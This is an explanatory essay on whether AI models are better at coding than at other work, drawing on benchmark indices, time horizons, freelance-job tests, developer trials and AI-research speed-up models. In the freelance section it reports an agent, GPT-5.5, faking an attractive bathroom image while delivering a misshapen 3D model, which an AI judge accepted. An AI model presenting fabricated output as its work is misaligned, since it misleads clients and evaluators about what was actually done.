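Raw benchmark percentages can't settle whether models are better at coding than at other things. thezvi lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.3% on DeepSWE, 67% on the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, and 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark. Comparing these scores directly would suggest that the model is good at programming, decent at medicine and very poor at law.

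But within coding alone, the same model scores 85.6% on ProgramBench and 49.1% on FrontierCode. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, it scores 89% with partial credit and 55% without. GPT-6 Astra scores 8.6% on the legal benchmark, so either models are poor at legal work or the benchmark is very hard.

Human baselines and time horizons avoid this problem by measuring models against people. If practising lawyers also scored around 10%, for instance, Fable 5.2's 7.2% would be respectable. But the choice of people matters, since comparing a model with professional programmers on code and with members of the public on pictures sets a much higher standard for code. A purely statistical approach infers the difficulty of each test from the scores of many models, without using human results.

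### One scale for many tests

The best-known result of the statistical approach is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores climb as ability rises. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. METR fits the same S-shaped curve, but it takes difficulty from human time, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate it from the scores.

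Take two made-up models and two tests, a quiz and a coding test, and set α to 1 for both. The scale needs an anchor, so let the quiz have difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on the quiz, which puts its ability at ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Model B scores 95%, which puts it at about 3. B also scores 50% on the coding test, so that test's difficulty must equal B's ability. A has never taken the coding test, but the formula now predicts its score:

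1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 3))) ≈ 12%

| | Quiz (difficulty 0) | Coding test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 73% | 12% (predicted) |
| Model B (ability 3) | 95% | 50% |

Now suppose A takes the coding test after all and gets 30%. A may be unusually good at code for a model of its general ability, or the test may have a slope of 0.42 instead of 1, which would also give A 30% and B 50%. Two models aren't enough to decide between these explanations. Testing many models can help, because a flatter slope changes the predicted scores for all of them, while A being unusually good at code affects only A's score.

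Ho and colleagues estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by minimizing squared errors across 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI sets the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led with 173.4, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 169.8.

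This index can't be used to compare coding directly with other abilities. If every model suddenly became excellent at coding, scores on coding tests would rise together, and the fit would assign those tests a lower difficulty. The separate indices for software and mathematics in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* have the same limit, because Epoch AI scales them all to the general index. A software value of 160 means that a model does as well on software tests as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The software index can show which models are relatively strong at software, but not whether models are generally better at software than at mathematics or improving faster at it.

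According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's models have in most generations done better on software than their general index predicts. They have done worse on mathematics than it predicts, though the two values were within a point of each other for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### What is left after general ability

Models that are good at coding are usually good at other things too, which suggests that coding is not a separate ability. When Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as a second coding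 test would. Part of this agreement is trivial, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at practically everything.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains once general ability is taken out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation. The first sum accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), 0.25 for most of a research mathematics benchmark and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so coding contributes to general ability in much the same way as science does.

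The second sum was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they did well at tasks with many steps, such as office work in a simulated company or operating a computer, and badly at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 had the lowest. Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But SWE-bench Verified isn't among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights, so the pattern describes agents' work in general better than it describes programming.

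Epoch AI suggested two possible reasons why one number captures so much. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many unrelated abilities may rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's investment in agents apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Training experiments test this more directly, and they show that practice on code improves performance in some fields but not others (see the section on training).

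In August 2026 other researchers extended the index from one ability to four. Models had taken only 6% of the tests in their table, so the researchers needed extra assumptions to get a stable answer. One was that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. The four abilities were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and a leftover group of older question-and-answer tests. Coding was not a separate ability, and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro fell under agentic work, along with a benchmark of freelance jobs in design, video and other fields.

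The best coding models also differ in which tasks they do well. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are the two best models, but their scores on individual tasks correlate at only 0.42. Their scores differ by 40 points or more on 14 of about 100 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six. Each model tried each task five times, so chance explains some of these differences, but probably not gaps this large. A company choosing between the two would learn more from trying both on its own code than from comparing their average scores.

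### Human time in other fields

In July 2025, when models were far weaker than they are now, METR compared their abilities across fields by how long the tasks take humans. It estimated time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. For some benchmarks it had only an overall percentage, so it assumed that success rates fall with task length as steeply as they do on its software tasks. The individual estimates are rough.

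Software, mathematics contests and science questions had similar time horizons, of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Coding was therefore in the leading group but not ahead of the others in it. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 50 amounts to a lag of just under two years. OSWorld had attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so models may often have known what to do but clicked in the wrong place. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

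In January 2026 METR repeated the findings on mathematics and computer use, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. Fable 5.2's score of 55% on the strict version of OSWorld 2.1 suggests that computer use has improved a lot since then, but we can't convert that score into a horizon without knowing how long the tasks take humans.

### Mathematics and eyesight

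Mathematics is now the best reason to doubt that coding is models' strongest ability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The coding benchmarks contain nothing comparable, since good programmers know how to do even the hardest tasks, such as rewriting Git in another language. However, a single theorem proved with an expert's guidance is better evidence of what a model can do at its best than of how well it does everyday work.

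thezvi reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This was a feat of programming as well as mathematics. It is hard to rank the two abilities against each other when some of the best mathematics is written as code.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasts results like these with tasks that most people find easy. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant. Errors in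 visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

That 73% is a share of the errors, so it depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues also accepted a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam tends to overrepresent whatever models are bad at. But models also do poorly on other visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, then near the top of the coding benchmarks, solved three of the 85.

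Those models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger visual test, GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trails an Alibaba model on colour perception. Most coding tasks come as text, so weak vision seldom affects a model's score. The training collections described earlier also tend to leave out projects with a graphical interface, where weak vision would matter.

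### Freelance jobs

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to judging many kinds of work by one standard. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI built it from real freelance commissions. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture, data analysis and video animation. People compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, judging logos and web applications alike by whether a client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well as the professional.

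When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

According to Scale AI, cited in the same article, agents do best at audio, images such as logos, written reports, and finding and organising data. They have the most trouble with jobs where many files have to be consistent with one another, such as a building plan or a 3D model of a house, and they often fail at programming projects too.

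This result counts against the comparative reading, since coding isn't among the things that models do best here. How strongly is hard to judge, because Welingelichte Kringen gives no success rates by field. Clients who commission games and web applications also care how these look and feel, and judging that takes visual perception that models lack. But the result fits what maintainers found when they reviewed patches, which is that code that runs often isn't good enough to accept.

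The agents also do this work inside Claude Code or Codex, which are harnesses for programmers. The Center for AI Safety added a tool that lets the agents operate the screen. One of the programs available to them, OpenSCAD, creates 3D designs from written code. Some of the agents' success in design may therefore be partly due to their coding ability.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents succeed slightly more often on projects that took the professionals longer. Models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly, but they can produce in minutes a digital artwork that takes a person hours. METR's comparison partly avoids this problem because it fits a separate curve to each field, but a single time horizon covering law, design and code would mean very little.

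Such comparisons are slow because people have to judge the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge calibrated on older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block. A judge had to open the 3D file to see this. Code is much easier to check, which helps to explain why there is so much more evidence about coding than about work such as interior design.

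### Points without units

Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection in August 2026, that none of these scales has meaningful units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Lewis argues that we have no comparable scale of ability, which we would need to say how much better one model is than another or how fast models are improving.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. With a slope of 1, the formula above counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as one unit of ability, and a rise from 73% to 88% as another. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis also found that the models' index values and their ranks have a correlation of about 0.97,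 so replacing the index with rank changes little.

Time horizons are expressed in hours, but Lewis doubts that hours measure ability. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about 12. If ability rose in proportion, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Converting one scale into the other doesn't help much either, because the relationship between them has drifted so far in a year. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, Fable 5.2, which is 23 points above GPT-5, would have about 26 times GPT-5's horizon, or some 90 hours. The longest horizon METR reported for public models that month was 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. Wide margins of error could account for part of the difference.

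Lewis accepts that the scales can rank models, and that people can often tell a large gap from a small one. Specific facts also remain meaningful, such as whether a client accepts the work or a proof passes verification. Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary, because a dollar of value means something by itself.

A model's abilities can be compared without a common unit by ranking the model against people in each field. A model that did better than 95% of professional programmers at programming but only 40% of lawyers at legal work would be better at programming than at legal work. Very few benchmarks have tested enough people to allow this. The four-ability extension of Epoch AI's index makes a rough comparison with groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. It puts the best models of summer 2026 above every group on tests of scientific knowledge,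 below the experts on abstract puzzles, and about level with a skilled generalist on agentic work, which includes the coding tests. However, the human figures for agentic work rest on a handful of measurements, and four of the ten runs of the analysis put people much lower on that scale. By those estimates, the models would soon pass even the expert committees.

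## Trials and records of software developers using AI

Benchmarks test a model on prepared tasks, but employers care more about uplift, the change in people's speed or output from giving them AI. A model that scores well may provide no uplift, because checking its patch can take a developer longer than writing one. The best evidence about uplift comes from randomised trials, which randomly select the people who may use AI or the tasks they may use it on. If results with and without AI differ by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely cause.

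### Two trials with opposite results

Early trials used small exercises. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as fast as they could. Some used GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) put the speedup at 56%, but object that the exercise was very basic, that the programmers could see the tests, and that the model had probably trained on many similar programs.

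*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random group of developers before giving it to the rest. The companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, according to MIT Sloan. Across 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs, Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

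Becker and colleagues at METR found the opposite. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on the same large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, from those projects and forecast how long each would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

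Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

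Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

The two trials' results disagree even when converted to the same unit. A developer who takes 19% longer per task finishes 16% fewer tasks in the same hours, while Cui and colleagues found that developers finished 26% more.

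A likelier explanation is that the developers differed in how much they already knew. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. At the three companies, the less experienced developers gained most. Someone who has maintained a clinic's booking system for years has to tell the AI which other code uses a shared date function, or correct its patch afterwards. The AI may save a newcomer an hour of searching through the code.

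METR's projects were also unusually demanding, with more than a million lines of code on average, high standards for contributions, and conventions that the developers knew but the AI missed. The tools differed too, though the newer one gave the worse result. A developer can reject a suggested line at a glance but has to read an agent's hundred-line patch before deciding whether to keep it.

Finally, Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, while METR timed tasks that the developers had defined in advance. A count can rise without anyone doing more work. If the clinic's programmer submits the fix as two pull requests, one for confirmation emails and one for reminders, the count doubles. But a count can also rise because AI makes it worthwhile to do small jobs that the programmer would otherwise have skipped, a benefit that METR's design misses.

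### How a trial can miss the tasks where AI helps most

In February, METR (2026) reported the results of a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

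METR considers these figures unreliable as estimates of the real effect, and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Suppose two developers each have ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI saves the first developer half an hour on each of six tasks and three and three-quarter hours on each of the other four. It halves the second developer's time on every task.

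| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, six ordinary tasks | 30 | 27 | −10% |
| First developer, four tasks that suit AI | 20 | 5 | −75% |
| Second developer, all ten tasks | 50 | 25 | −50% |
| All 20 tasks | 100 | 57 | −43% |

The second developer declines to join the trial, and the first submits only the six ordinary tasks. The trial then measures a saving of 10%, although AI would save 43% across all the work. Randomisation can't correct this, because it starts after the developers have chosen whether to join and which tasks to submit. The 10% is accurate for the six tasks, but they aren't typical of the work as a whole.

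The size of the bias depends on whether developers know which tasks suit AI. If the first developer was wrong, and AI saves only 10% on the other four tasks as well, holding them back does not bias the estimate. Developers in the first trial badly misjudged AI's average effect, so they may misjudge this too. METR also notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

A different bias arises after the coin flip. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, and AI looks less useful than it is. Timing tasks has also become harder, because a developer who supervises two agents at once for an hour may record an hour for each task.

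The first trial had some of the same problems. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be somewhat overstated, even for early 2025.

### A larger trial in August 2026

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that avoids part of this problem. Stanford researchers randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group had no AI, a second had Copilot with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest type of model, and a third could also use Sonnet and Opus. The firm withdrew everyone's usual AI tools without warning, and employees learned their group only when they logged in, so nobody could stay away to avoid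 working without AI.

The participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven tasks in an internal application whose code had never been online. In one block the tasks came as precise specifications, while in the other participants had to work out the same requirements from interviews with a non-programmer. Hidden tests graded the code. The same models also attempted every task alone, which should show how much the people contributed.

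The trial could understate the benefit of AI because the researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, which excludes work that AI can already do almost unaided. It could also overstate the benefit, because a task with no submission scores zero, so if people without AI get discouraged and give up, that will count in AI's favor. The registry entry lists neither results nor the versions of the models that participants used. Even with results, the trial couldn't establish how much AI helps people who know their project well, because participants spend only a day on unfamiliar code.

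A much smaller comparison suggests that the type of work still matters. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a robotics company worked with and without an agent on two days. The agent led to equal or better results on both days for only one task, which involved very repetitive code. The developers had little experience with agents, and the gap in code quality narrowed by the second day, so practice may matter as well.

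### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimate for the value of their work was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

These answers can both be true. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her main project, where AI makes her one and a half times as fast, so she does what used to take 45 hours. In the other 10 hours she builds charts and small tools that would have taken 75 hours by hand. Without AI she would need 120 hours to do all this, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 75 hours on the charts and tools. If they are worth as much to her team as 15 hours of her old work, her week's output is worth 60 hours of her old work, or 1.5 times as much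 as before.

METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who knew how far off developers' estimates had been in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could check, and it concluded that both had exaggerated. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

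Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found a similar pattern across the research literature. Studies based on developers' impressions are largely positive, while those with objective measurements or statistical tests include many more neutral and negative results. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, typically about five per study, so their results are hard to combine into one estimate.

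### Traces of AI in public code

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits. A commit is a batch of changes saved to a project's history. By default, Claude Code adds a line to each commit naming itself as co-author, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses this line to find Claude Code's work in public projects.

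The count leaves out all private projects, other companies' agents, code that people paste from a chat window, and commits where the developer has removed the line. So the share of code written with AI could be far above 4%. But a commit may change one word or a thousand lines, and if agents commit their work more often than people do, their share of commits will exceed their share of the work.

Comparing agents by how often projects merge their pull requests is also risky. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that most such studies don't separate the effects of the model, the tool and the person using it. An agent that is popular with experts may have a high merge rate because experts give clearer instructions and discard bad patches before anyone else sees them. Some projects also merge pull requests with almost no review.

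Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used Microsoft's records to follow engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in the first full week of January 2026. They predicted how many pull requests these early users would have merged without the agents, based on the records of engineers who never used either. By the end of April, the early users had merged 24% more than predicted, plus or minus about ten percentage points. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so this is the gain from adding an agent to older AI tools.

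When Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October, before the rollout, they found no effect. This is reassuring, but some engineers may still have taken up an agent just as they began a busy project. Workload could also affect their finding that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one, since an engineer who spends a week in meetings has less reason to use an agent and less code to merge.

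Engineers who used only Copilot's agent gained 25% in the weeks they used it, compared with 11% for those who used only Claude Code. But the two groups may have done different work. Microsoft also employs all three researchers and owns the company that makes Copilot.

### From lines of code to finished software

Does the extra code become extra software? Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because people without a recorded AI tool in 2026 may be using one privately. This table shows their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone:

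| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

A study that counted lines of code would therefore report a far larger gain than the 30% that a count of releases would show. The same caution applies to figures from AI companies. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026) notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research.

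Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling numbers to bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and more code can't replace that work. In their model, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. As a simplified example, let software output Y depend equally on code X and human effort H, both of which start at 1:

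Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises to (1/16 + 1/2)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21. Even with unlimited code, output can't exceed (1/2)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model links several stages of this kind, but the result is similar. A huge increase in code yields a modest increase in software until people spend more time on the other stages or AI takes those over too.

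Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hasn't, and a larger share of apps now has almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to attract users. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, such as a tool for the clinic's staff.

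Epoch AI tried to measure how much work developers did, rather than count what they produced. It had three models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each working day of 41 core contributors. The total exceeded 24 hours on about 1% of these days in the last quarter of 2025 and on 8% in the second quarter of 2026. On those days, either the engineers had substantial help or the models' estimates were far too high. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler.

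### Bugs, incidents and other people's time

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' output had risen, but bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and the time spent on review had all grown several times faster.

Bugs per developer would rise even if quality stayed the same, because each developer produces more code. Better tools for finding bugs would also raise the number. Incidents per pull request adjusts for the number of pull requests but not for their size, and larger ones have more room for mistakes. If a company's developers merge 20% more pull requests and each one is twice as likely to cause an incident, incidents per pull request rise by 100%, but total incidents rise by 140%. None of these measures captures code that works today but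 will have to be rewritten next year, which worried the maintainers who reviewed AI patches.

Some of the extra work also falls on colleagues. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed engineers about what made them lose time with coding agents. Of 67 answers, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output, including fixes that looked plausible, and 18% mentioned the effort of checking. But the survey's question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool. If an engineer saved two hours by submitting an unchecked patch that took a colleague three hours to review, the survey would count it as a gain.

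### Usage and revenue

Willison quotes a report from the third quarter of 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and that Anthropic had told investors it had 6,000 customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year. These sums cover writing, research and customer service as well as code.

The payment company Ramp estimates which models businesses pay for from the billing records of 70,000 businesses that use its cards. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models, and Fable 5, which is more capable but more expensive, accounted for 8%. Price evidently matters to these customers as well as ability, so spending doesn't measure ability alone. Reputation also affects usage data. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by type of work and can show how much people use Claude for code, but programmers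 who choose Claude because of its reputation for coding raise that share.

Spending is also a cost to the customer, and an agent that needs 30 attempts to fix a bug brings in more revenue than one that fixes it on the first attempt. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote an estimate that one Meta employee's token use cost the company over $1.4 million in 30 days. Customers who keep paying presumably expect to benefit, but so did the developers in METR's first trial, who were slower with AI.

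### What one impressive project can establish

Anthropic's best-known demonstration is the operating system that more than 1,000 Fable 5.2 subagents wrote in eight days. According to Hindustan Times, the system has a login screen, permanent file storage and a built-in version of Claude. If Anthropic's account is right, the project shows, without the need for a benchmark score, that a model in a suitable harness can coordinate a very large programming job well enough that the result runs. That would have been hard to believe a year earlier.

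One success gives almost no information about how often such projects succeed. If a model has a 5% chance of completing such a project, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one success to announce. Outsiders can't tell how many attempts Anthropic made, though it may have needed only one.

CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) points out that Anthropic had released neither the operating system nor its source code, so nobody else could judge how good or secure the code was. CNews also notes that in March 2026, a GitHub user called Viralcode used AI to produce Vib-OS, which boots, has windows and can run games. An individual using earlier models could therefore already produce a system that starts up and looks familiar. Anthropic's version may be much better, but outsiders would need the code, or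 a few months of ordinary use, to establish that.

A smaller project is easier to assess because its author published more details. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how the model wrote the core of a system that can load real Windows drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware. When readers doubted that this was possible in the time, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* cited the session's transcript, which showed about 407,000 tokens of output, most of them for a core of roughly 5,100 lines that the model booted only once. The drivers are a good test because other people wrote them for Windows and nobody adapted them to suit the model. But the 38 minutes cover only the core, and finishing the system took another eight days, mostly of debugging, with a different model.

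Demonstrations inside existing companies are better evidence of useful work, but their claims about time saved are harder to check. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model for a migration across a 50-million-line codebase, and that the model had done months of engineering work in days. Stripe can check whether the migrated code works, but the figure of months is an estimate of how long its engineers would have taken without AI. Developers in METR's first trial got that kind of estimate wrong even for tasks of about two hours.

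## Tests of autonomous AI research

AI companies make language models by writing and running software, so a company that speeds up its own programmers with coding agents may get better coding agents sooner. This gives governments and safety researchers a reason to care about coding that doesn't apply to most other abilities, such as drafting contracts. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Several benchmarks now test how much of this research a model can do without people.

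### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher has an idea for making a model learn from less data. She changes the training program, fixes the bugs this causes, trains a small model, waits, and compares the result with the old program's. If the new version looks better, she must decide whether the improvement is real and whether it would also appear in a model a thousand times larger. Nearly all of this is software work, apart from the waiting and the deciding. The argument is that models can do much of that work, which will speed up research and produce better models that can do still more of it.

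It is unclear how much software work limits research. METR (2026) interviewed two people who had each set several records in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Once they had a good idea, they usually wrote the code quickly, in one case within ten minutes. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." An agent that only wrote the final patch faster would have saved them very little time. But they also tested the failed ideas in code, so an agent that could test many ideas quickly might have saved them much more.

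It is also uncertain whether models do research well enough. Research usually has no hidden tests to catch mistakes, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. If an agent makes an error in an experiment and the result looks plausible, the researcher may drop a good idea or spend weeks on a bad one.

The last step of the argument, from better models to still faster research, depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. METR uses a standard economic model for this:

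growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is efficiency, such as how fast a training program runs, R is research effort, and β describes how much harder further improvements get as A rises. If β is 1, a program that is already twice as efficient needs twice as much effort for its next 1% gain. If β is 0, the next 1% always takes the same effort. In the training contest, METR estimates that the effort per 1% hardly changed while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which puts β near 0. This favours the argument, since twice the research effort would then keep producing twice the rate of progress. However, METR doubts that the effort per 1% would stay this stable over a wider range, and its figures rest partly on a language model's guesses at how long each improvement took.

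### The bottleneck formula

Even a very fast programmer can't make a training run finish sooner by typing faster. Let p be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unchanged part and p/s for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 of them ten times faster, those 60 shrink to 6. The other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the 60 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 40, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times.

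| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share twice as fast | That share ten times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

A company in the first row, whose AI does its share of the work ten times as fast, would gain little from still faster agents. Agents 100 times as fast would speed up the whole project by a factor of only 2.46. Agents that could take over another fifth of the work, still at ten times the speed, would raise the factor to 3.6. Forecasts of AI research therefore depend more on whether models can learn the tasks they now do badly than on whether they get even better at coding.

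The limit of 2.5 applies only if the other 40 hours never change, but software work can reduce them. Suppose 30 of the 40 hours are spent waiting for experiments, and an agent makes the training program run twice as fast. The waiting falls to 15 hours and the whole project to 31, a speed-up of 3.2. A company can also run more projects at once, which produces more results per year without making any single project faster.

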